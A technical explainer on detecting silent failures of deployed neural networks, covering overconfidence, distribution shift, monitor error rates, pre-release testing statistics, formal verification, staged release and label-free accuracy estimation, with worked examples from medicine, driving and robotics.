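# Detecting failures of deployed neural networks, in operation and after the fact

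## What a silent failure is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. A training program tunes the weights on example data until the function's outputs match the desired ones. Neural networks now read medical scans, screen payments for fraud, steer vehicles and robot arms, and write text and computer code. All of them make mistakes. Failure detection means finding those mistakes through tests before release, automatic checks during operation, comparison with outcomes that arrive later, and investigation after an accident.

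A silent failure is a wrong or harmful output that comes with no error message, low-confidence signal or other warning. Detecting failures is hard because a network's wrong outputs often look just like its right ones.

### Why a network always returns an answer

In the simplest design, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, set out for newcomers, a network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a photograph, the first list holds the brightness values of the pixels. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer yields one score z per class, and a formula called softmax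 turns the K scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Engineers usually read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence.

A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant converts its two scores into confidences that add up to one. Scores of 5.6 for benign and 1.0 for malignant, for example, give a confidence of 0.99 in "benign". The calculation cannot return "no answer", so even a photograph of a kitchen chair, if it has the right number of pixels, gets two confidences that add up to one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from driving, in which a dog crosses the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs, so none of its possible outputs is correct.

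Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks gives high confidence on such inputs. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The gap between the top score and each of the others then widens in proportion to α. Softmax confidence depends only on these gaps, so it tends to 1. In the skin example, doubling the gap from 4.6 to 9.2 raises the confidence from 99% to 99.99%.

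The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly cover images, and the evidence there comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its confidence in its top prediction averaged 0.95 on test images of the same kind, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. Cheng and colleagues fed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network for recognising handwritten digits, and it gave about 4,000 of them a confidence between 0.95 and 1.

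Training can reduce the problem. When Hein and colleagues also trained their network to score all classes equally on noise images, its average confidence on images of house numbers fell to 0.26. But it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much closer in style to the training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later added an extra class to the network and proved that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high far from the data. This helps with inputs like the kitchen chair, but much less with a misleading photograph of a real lesion.

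### Loud failures and silent ones

Suppose a clinic's camera software sends the skin classifier a damaged file. The program stops and writes an error message, which an engineer can use to start investigating. The next day the clinic sends an undamaged photograph of a malignant lesion that is small, pale and round. The classifier returns "benign, 0.99" in the usual time and format, and the patient goes home.

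Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, found such errors when they held back all images from one clinic during training. Some malignant lesions from that clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and the classifier classified them as benign with high confidence. Better calibration would not eliminate silent failures. If a classifier is well calibrated, 99% of its predictions at 99% confidence are correct, so 100 out of 10,000 such predictions are wrong, and each of those is a silent failure. Bungert and colleagues compared nine ways of scoring confidence on four biomedical tasks, and substantial rates of silent failure remained in three of them.

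Many faults in conventional software trigger a warning or an exception, whereas machine learning systems "tend to fail silently", according to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). Ordinary programs can also compute wrong results without raising an error. Whether a failure is silent also depends on what the operator checks. For services built on large language models, *FailureAtlas* (2026) counts crashes and error codes as loud. In the failures it counts as silent, the service returns "HTTP 200 OK", the web's standard code for success, even though it has dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model. A check of only status codes and response times would miss these faults, but comparing the conversation sent with the conversation processed could catch the dropped part.

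Confident errors do practical damage because deployed vision systems commonly accept confident predictions automatically and set aside only the doubtful ones, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Their detector also uses the distance between an image's internal features and those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. By their account, it cannot catch an input that is typical of the wrong class, as the small, pale, round malignancy may be.

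### Three kinds of distribution shift

Some silent failures occur even when the data a model receives resembles its training data. Ferreira and colleagues cite a leading image classifier with an accuracy close to 91% on test data of this kind, so about one answer in eleven is wrong. Failures become more frequent under distribution shift, when the data the model receives in operation differs from its training data.

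Write x for an input and y for its label, the correct answer or true outcome against which one can score the model's output. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is the correct one, and P(y given x) how probable each answer is for a particular input. Their joint distribution splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

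P(x, y) = P(y given x) · P(x) = P(x given y) · P(y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A hospital begins to treat older patients |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Influenza becomes more common in winter |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | A new guideline changes which readings count as disease |

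Label shift can make a classifier's predictions wrong even though it treats each input exactly as it did in training. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example of a dengue outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose that a certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of dengue patients and 10% of other patients. If 5% of all patients have dengue, a patient with these symptoms has a 30% probability of having it. If the outbreak raises the share of patients with dengue from 5% to 30%, that probability rises to 77%. A classifier that still predicts "probably not dengue" from these symptoms is then wrong about most of the patients who have them.

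The outbreak is visible in the inputs because the share of patients with these symptoms rises from 13.5% to 31%. Pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so no check on the inputs alone can detect it. For example, if a guideline lowers the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, the correct answer for a patient at 135 changes even though the reading is the same as last year.

Real changes seldom fit one row of the table. Covariate shift and label shift can occur together, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism of methods that assume only one of them. The terms also vary. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions, which can be observed without knowing any correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues stress that data change constantly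 in practice, often with no effect on accuracy. An alarm about changed data is therefore only indirect evidence of failure.

### When the network's actions choose its next inputs

If the skin classifier errs on one patient, the error doesn't affect the next patient's photograph. A learned controller, which roboticists also call a policy, is a network that chooses actions from sensor readings. Each action changes the scene that the sensors record next, so an error can affect the controller's later inputs.

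A network that steers a car can cause covariate shift through its own errors. If a slight error puts the car 20 centimetres too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from that position. Training data collected from careful drivers contain few such images, so the next steering command is more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further. This can happen within seconds, even if nothing on the road has changed.

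Suppose a controller makes 200 decisions in one run (one attempt at a task from start to finish), with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each decision. If errors had no after-effects, the average run would contain 0.2 wrong decisions. In the worst case, a single error takes the machine into unfamiliar situations from which it never recovers, so every later decision is wrong too, and the average rises to about 19. For an error rate ε and a run of T decisions, the average number of wrong decisions then grows roughly as εT²/2 instead of εT, as long as εT is well below one. A controller that can recover from small deviations falls somewhere between the two.

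Concept shift can also affect learned controllers for traffic signals, such as the one described in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), which reads the number of vehicles in each lane. After traffic patterns in the city change, the same count can lead to a very different queue a few minutes later, and the old signal timing may no longer work.

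In both examples, each command can look valid on its own. The failure shows over the whole run, so engineers usually score controllers and their alarms per run. Software agents built on language models have the same loop, because their earlier text and commands become part of their later input.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor is a separate procedure that checks a deployed model as it runs and raises an alarm when some score passes a threshold. Suppose a robot arm tries 100 times to place a cup on a shelf while a monitor runs.

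| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Successful runs | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of failures for which it raises none, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. A lower alarm threshold usually reduces misses at the price of more false alarms. (Bungert and colleagues count by the prediction instead of the run, so that a false alarm in their sense is a correct prediction with low confidence.)

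The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common failures are. In the table, 4 of the 19 alarms are false, about one in five. If the robot improved until only 2 runs in 100 failed, and the monitor kept its two error rates, 100 runs would produce about 5 false alarms and 1.5 genuine ones on average. Roughly three alarms in four would then be false, and staff might well begin to ignore them.

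Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm. If the cup slips at second 12 and the alarm comes at second 14, the delay is two seconds. Cheng and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a car whose vision system processes ten images a second. If the system overlooks an obstacle and the monitor needs five more images to detect the error, a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres before it begins to brake. An alarm after the collision would still count as a detection in the table above, so a miss rate means little without the delay.

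### Four moments at which someone can notice

A monitor can first detect a failure before the system acts on an output. At that point it has the input, the output and the network's internal values, but not the correct answer. It can reject an input that looks unlike the training data.

During a run, more evidence accumulates, but there is still no label to check the output against. Cheng and colleagues list the indirect methods: comparing with another sensor, checking against physical laws or other prior knowledge, checking consistency from one moment to the next, and observing the network's internal activity. If a pedestrian vanishes from one camera image and reappears in the next, the perception system has probably made an error. This stage exists mainly for controllers and agents, because a single prediction is over as soon as the network makes it.

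The outcome, if it ever arrives, shows whether the network was right, for example whether the cup is on the shelf or whether a biopsy confirms the classifier's output. In medicine, labels are often late, expensive or missing, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Clinicians tend to check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, and considerable harm may occur before they notice a decline. The average accuracy they look at can also hide a collapse in one group of patients. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

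If all that fails, someone outside the operation, such as a patient, a customer, a journalist or the police, reports harm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long detection can take. It classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, and the median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours. In five of the 36, the fault lay in the evaluation of the system, the procedure that should have exposed errors. All five were silent, with a median time to detection of 720 hours, or 30 days. The sample is small and limited to incidents with documented harm, which excludes failures nobody has noticed, so it cannot show how common silent failures are among deployed systems.

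## What testing before release can rule out

Before release, engineers can run a network in simulation as often as they like without harming anyone. They first have to define failure, which for a machine usually means exceeding a limit on something they can measure. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a system that steers an aircraft along a runway as it taxis. Its network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A run is safe if the aircraft stays within a chosen distance of the line, which was 40 feet in one experiment.

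A hand-written steering program would have to meet the same limit, but engineers could also read it and check what each line does. The behaviour of a network trained from examples comes from thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "turn back towards the centre line". Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers on the problem. They judged IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, inapplicable to neural control software because it did not recommend AI techniques for such systems. Engineers can still test a network on many inputs, or prove something about every input in a given set.

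### Searching for failures

Developers usually test a network on examples they held back from training. According to Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, scores on these examples generally do not realistically reflect accuracy in service, where inputs vary more. Programmers find odd cases in ordinary software by running it on many automatically generated inputs, but this works badly for camera images because almost every random grid of pixels is noise. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that generating images as varied as those in service is as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly.

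Testing in a simulator can reveal some failures before release. Researchers connected a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft to a flight simulator and used a statistical model to pick each next test, favoring settings near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe runs. The network's training images showed the runway at 9 am. Simulated runs mostly succeeded until about 1 pm, when the success rate dropped sharply, apparently because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. The researchers also blacked out a small square of the image, as an insect on the lens might. This made little difference in most positions but caused large errors near the horizon and near the front wheel.

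Developers can fix the failures such a search finds. But the search does not measure how often the system will fail in service, because it favours troublesome settings over common ones. It is also limited to conditions the simulator can reproduce, so a search using a simulator that drew no shadows would have missed the afternoon problem.

### How many clean runs are enough

To show that failures are rare, engineers need runs that resemble ordinary service, and a lot of them. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

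(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials would be less than 5%.

For a target of one failure in 100,000 runs, the rule requires 300,000 runs without a failure. At one run a minute, day and night, that takes about seven months. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000 runs.

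The rule of three is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) reminded surgeons reporting series of operations without a death that a complication that has not occurred is still possible. By the rule, 60 operations without a death exclude only a death rate above 5%.

Medical guidance also offers two cautions that apply to neural networks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a tester counts a run as clean whenever no error message appears, 300,000 clean runs may include thousands of silent failures. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age group. If only 3,000 of the 300,000 runs took place at night, the upper limit on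 the failure rate at night is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the target.

### The mileage problem

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

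Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20%, if it equalled the human rate, would require a test long enough for about 96 deaths. That is 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

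Road tests are much more useful for frequent failures. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet is no worse. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) names two earlier aerospace works, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, as predecessors of this kind of analysis. He also quotes Phil Koopman, who considers the calculation dated because later work has explored many reasons why a good mileage record might not establish acceptable safety.

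The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions the network will meet in service, neither of which is easy to guarantee. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so 300,000 repetitions of one recorded scene amount to a single trial. A taxiing system tested only in the morning could pass many trials without a failure and still leave the runway at 2 pm. Distribution shift after release also weakens the result, because the trials no longer resemble service. Retraining changes the network, so strictly speaking the count has to start again with every new version.

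### What a proof covers

Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof about every input in a stated set, instead of relying on a sample of runs. An engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that the network gives an output in Y for every input in X. If it fails, it may have found a counterexample, which is an input in X with an unacceptable output, or run out of time. The method needs fixed weights, and Zhang and Li note that a network that keeps learning in service requires checks during operation.

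Many verification programs calculate upper and lower bounds on a network's values, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the program first bounds each term between 0 and 1, but adding these bounds only shows that y is at most 2. It then splits the input range at zero. The first term is zero when x is negative, and the second is zero when x is positive, so y is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the claim. In a large network, many neurons may need such a split, and each split can double the number of cases.

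In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen such programs on shared tasks. The examples below illustrate the range.

| Network | Weights | Input numbers that vary | What the program has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone returns to a stable state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice obeys ten written properties |
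| Image classifier for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes do not alter the class |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to chosen pixels do not alter the class |

The best program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. This rate applies to tasks that the participants had voted to include, usually with time limits of seconds or minutes. In a separate run on 60,000 tasks with image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN left about 5% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. One of these classifiers was right on 83.5% of its test images, but the program could prove for only 66% of the test images that the answer stays right when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255.

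Verification programs can contain bugs. NeuralSAT, one of the better performers, returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN returned one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Ladner and colleagues warn that results in borderline cases can depend on how the calculation is done.

The choice of X, the set of inputs a proof covers, matters more than any of this. For an image classifier, X usually contains one photograph and all its slightly altered copies, so a proof for 200 photographs does not extend to the next one. Language is harder still, because it is difficult to list every way of phrasing a question. In one set of tasks, a small network with about 4,000 weights had to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of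 numbers. The proof covers a box around the lists for some known rephrasings, but not rephrasings whose lists fall outside it.

### Proofs about a controller and its surroundings

A controller's commands affect its later inputs, so a proof about a single output is not enough. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns only the network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, which covers the network together with the machine it controls. Their example of closed-loop verification is checking that a car keeps a safe distance for some period.

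In a closed-loop proof, the program starts with every position and speed the car might initially have. It calculates every command the network could give in those states, and uses equations of motion to find every state the car could reach a moment later. It repeats this until the end of the period. If no reachable state brings the car too close to the one in front, the property holds. The calculated sets are usually somewhat too large, because they include states the car can't reach. This excess can grow from step to step, which makes it difficult to prove the property over long periods.

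Some tasks in the 2026 competition avoid this by asking the program to prove only that, from every state in a defined safe region, the controller's next action keeps the machine inside that region. The same proof applies at every step, so the result holds for runs of any length. These tasks involve simple machines whose state is described by two to six numbers.

Either kind of proof depends on a mathematical model of the surroundings. In the drone task above, a small neural network that imitates a drone's motion in two dimensions replaces the real drone. The proof holds for that imitation, but a gust of wind or a worn rotor could make the real drone behave differently. Another task uses an aircraft taxiing controller like the one He and colleagues tested. A second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the environment.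 The proof covers only the images this network can generate. If it never generates the wing's shadow, the controller may still fail when that shadow appears in the afternoon, unless the system also checks during operation that the proof's assumptions hold.

For larger networks, Kaulen and colleagues describe a method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Like the rule of three, it leaves some chance of failure.

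### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, a new model processes live inputs, but the old system or a person still makes the decisions. Engineers record what the new model would have done. This exposes damaged inputs, slow responses and cases that the test data lacked, without putting anyone at risk from the model's mistakes.

Shadow running comes close to a full test for a predictor such as the skin classifier, because the classifier's predictions do not affect the next photograph. Engineers can compare the predictions with biopsy results as they come in. But biopsies exist only for patients whom doctors chose to examine further, so a malignant lesion that both the doctor and the model classified as harmless does not appear as an error.

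Shadow running leaves out the most important part of testing a learned controller, which is how its own actions affect what happens next. Suppose that at every camera image a steering network would move the car one centimetre further left than the human driver does. The recordings would show only tiny disagreements, because the driver keeps returning the car to the middle of the lane. If the network were in control and did not correct these errors, they would carry the car a metre to the left in ten seconds at ten images a second. Shadow running cannot show whether the network would correct them, because the car never gets into that position. It also cannot show how other drivers would react.

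Test drives with a safety driver have a similar gap, because once the driver takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Developers reconstruct this afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock describe, but their answer depends on assumptions about how the car and the other road users would have moved.

A staged release lets the model act, but at first only in a small share of cases. Suppose a delivery service makes 100,000 robot runs a day and gives a new controller 1% of them for three days. If the controller fails once in 1,000 runs, the service will see about three failures, compared with about 300 if it had switched over completely. If all 3,000 runs succeed, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A second stage at 10% for another three days brings the total to 33,000 runs and, if they all succeed, the limit to about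 1 in 11,000. To reach the target of 1 in 100,000, the service needs another 267,000 clean runs, which would take until the third day at full scale. Failures that rare are likely to appear first in full service.

Staged release can reveal the effects of the model's own actions, but only under the conditions of each stage. A controller released first in a dry city in summer has not been tested in snow. The stages must also last long enough for failures to become visible. If correct answers take a month to arrive, a service that expands the release every three days will have given everyone the new model before it can score any output.

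## Detecting trouble when the correct answers are unknown

Until the correct answers arrive, a monitor can use only the network's inputs and what the network computes from them. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers then use changes in the inputs or predictions as stand-ins for accuracy. These can work well, but only if certain assumptions about what has changed are true.

### Two worlds that look the same

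Suppose a hospital uses a network to predict from a patient's record whether the patient will return within 30 days of discharge. In world A, nurses visit patients at home after discharge, as they did when the hospital collected its training data, and 90% of the predictions are correct. In world B, the town has just closed the visiting service. The same patients arrive with the same records, so the network makes the same predictions. But many patients it predicted would not return do, and only 70% of the predictions are correct.

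A monitor without labels receives identical data in both worlds. It may also read the network's internal values or run a second network on the records, but all of these follow from the same records, so they are identical too. Let q be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm on these data. In world A every alarm is false, so the false-alarm rate is q. In world B every silence is a miss, so the miss rate is 1 − q. Therefore:

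false-alarm rate + miss rate = q + (1 − q) = 1

If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it misses 95% of failures of this kind. An alarm that ignored the patients and went off at random on one day in twenty would do just as well. More patients or better statistics do not help, because the monitor's data have the same distribution whether or not the network is failing.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

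Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Even an engineer who knew the full joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training data, and the full distribution of the new inputs, could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without a further assumption that fixes P(y given x) there. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

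An engineer can estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabeled data by assuming either covariate shift or label shift. For covariate shift, Garg and colleagues also require that the new data contain no kind of input that was absent from the training data. Under label shift, the engineer can infer from the new inputs how common each label has become. But the engineer has to know which of the two assumptions applies.

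In the dengue example, only 5% of patients have dengue at first, so a classifier that uses only the symptoms is most accurate if it predicts "no dengue" for everyone, which is correct for 95% of patients. Then the share of patients with the symptoms rises from 13.5% to 31%.

If the cause is an outbreak, this is label shift. The symptoms still appear in 80% of dengue patients and 10% of others, so the share d of patients who now have dengue satisfies 0.8d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.31, which gives d = 0.30. The classifier's accuracy has fallen to 70%.

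If the clinic has instead begun sending some people without symptoms elsewhere, this is covariate shift, and the risk of dengue is still 29.6% for a patient with the symptoms and 1.2% for one without them. The share with dengue is then 0.31 × 0.296 + 0.69 × 0.012, or about 10%, and the accuracy is 90%. The symptom records are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows about the clinic's new admission rule can choose the right calculation. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example with two bell curves, in which the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier.

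Another way to detect trouble is to recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a kitchen chair sent to a skin classifier. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best detector in a chosen family as the training data grow, whatever unfamiliar data it later receives from a given range.

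"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proved that learning to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone is impossible in general when the two overlap. The best decision about an input in the overlap depends on how often it occurs in the unfamiliar data, which cannot be learned from the training data. Even without overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but a practical amount of training data may still not be enough.

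By the same theory, however, a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the training images in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect a universal one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a looser definition of learnable, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones. Even under this definition, detection remains impossible to learn in some cases, including some where the familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap.

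A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still raise no alarm in world B, where every patient record is of a familiar kind.

### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test requires the fewest assumptions about labels but also supports the weakest conclusions. It compares a stored sample of older data with a recent sample and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, commonly 5%, the monitor raises an alarm.

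The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single number per input. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with a value of at most z. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the number is the skin classifier's confidence in "benign". If it was at most 0.9 for 40% of last year's photographs and for 65% of this week's, the gap at 0.9 is 0.25. With 100 photographs in each sample, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so the monitor raises an alarm.

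A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and statistical tests on that many numbers tend to lose power. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compared ways of condensing each image before testing. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and simulated shifts by, for example, adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that four of the methods detected.

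| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a second network trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs did best, which is convenient because the classifier already computes them. The method runs one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class. With ten classes, there are ten chances of a false alarm, so each test uses a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%.

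These averages combine strong shifts with weak ones, which are much harder to detect. With 100 images, the softmax method detected 82% of the strong shifts but only 14% of the weak ones, and with 10,000 images it still missed almost half of the weak ones. Condensing the data can also hide a change completely, because many different images produce the same softmax output.

In practice, the main problem with these tests is that they raise alarms about harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side, then gave it photographs taken from the other side. The test correctly detected a change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test also raised an alarm about the standard split of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had assumed was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right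 than those in the test set, and the p-value for this difference was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Larger samples make this worse. With 10,000 images in each sample instead of 100, the gap needed for an alarm shrinks from about 0.19 to 0.019. A busy service will therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter, unless its engineers also set a minimum difference worth reporting.

To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a network to distinguish old images from new, picked the images it most confidently classed as new, and compared the original classifier's answers on these with the correct labels. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. This is a good way to follow up an alarm, but it requires someone who can supply correct answers on demand.

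Another way to reduce harmless alarms is to test only those changes that affect the model's calculations. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares explanations of predictions instead of the inputs themselves. A feature attribution is the part of a prediction that a calculation assigns to one input feature. For a model that adds up weighted features which vary independently, a standard method called Shapley values sets the attribution of a feature to

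weight × (value of the feature − its average value)

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant's postcode a weight of zero. If applications start to come from new postcodes, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, but a test on the attributions does not, because the postcode's attribution is still zero. If incomes change and the model relies on income, the attributions change too, and they show the engineer which feature is responsible.

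Mougan Navarro reports that, in experiments with simulated data and real tables such as census records, shifts in attributions were a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than tests on the data. They can still raise alarms over harmless changes. For example, if the contribution of income rises and that of savings falls by the same amount, the attributions shift while the predictions stay the same. Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they are identical in worlds A and B.

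### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An operator usually wants to know how accurate the network still is. One simple estimate is its average confidence. If the network assigns an average probability of 0.93 to its chosen answers, the estimated accuracy is 93%. This works if the confidences are well calibrated on the new data, which they often are not.

Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labelled data from before release to find a threshold t such that

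share of old predictions with confidence below t = share of old predictions that were wrong

The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new predictions with confidence below the same t.

Suppose the skin classifier was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled photographs, with an average confidence of 0.97. It made 100 errors, and its 100 least confident predictions all have confidences below 0.72, so t is 0.72. Next month the clinic sends 1,000 new photographs. Average confidence falls to 0.93, so the simple estimate of accuracy is 93%, which is higher than the 90% measured before release even though the network has become less confident. On the same photographs, 250 predictions lie below 0.72, so the thresholded estimate is 75%.

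The method only assumes that errors and low-confidence predictions become more common at the same rate, so the 250 predictions below the threshold need not be the wrong ones. Garg and colleagues tested the method on photographs, satellite images and texts, after recalibrating the networks on labelled data from before the shift. They measured confidence by entropy, which describes how evenly a network spreads its softmax values over the classes. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points.

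| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with images from new sources | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Photographs of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Photographs of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Photographs of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

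The thresholded estimate was clearly better in every row, and an estimate that is off by one to four points is still useful. It was less accurate in the last two rows, where the classes stayed the same but the new images showed kinds of things that the training set lacked, as if a network had learned the class "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. An error of 18 points could make a failing model look acceptable.

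The method fails when the network is confident and wrong. Suppose the clinic's next 1,000 photographs include 800 of the usual kind and 200 of the small, pale, round malignancies that the classifier calls benign with 0.99 confidence. The classifier labels 720 of the usual photographs correctly, and the other 80 fall below the threshold. All 200 malignancies lie above it. The estimated accuracy is therefore 92%, two points higher than before, while the true accuracy is 72%.

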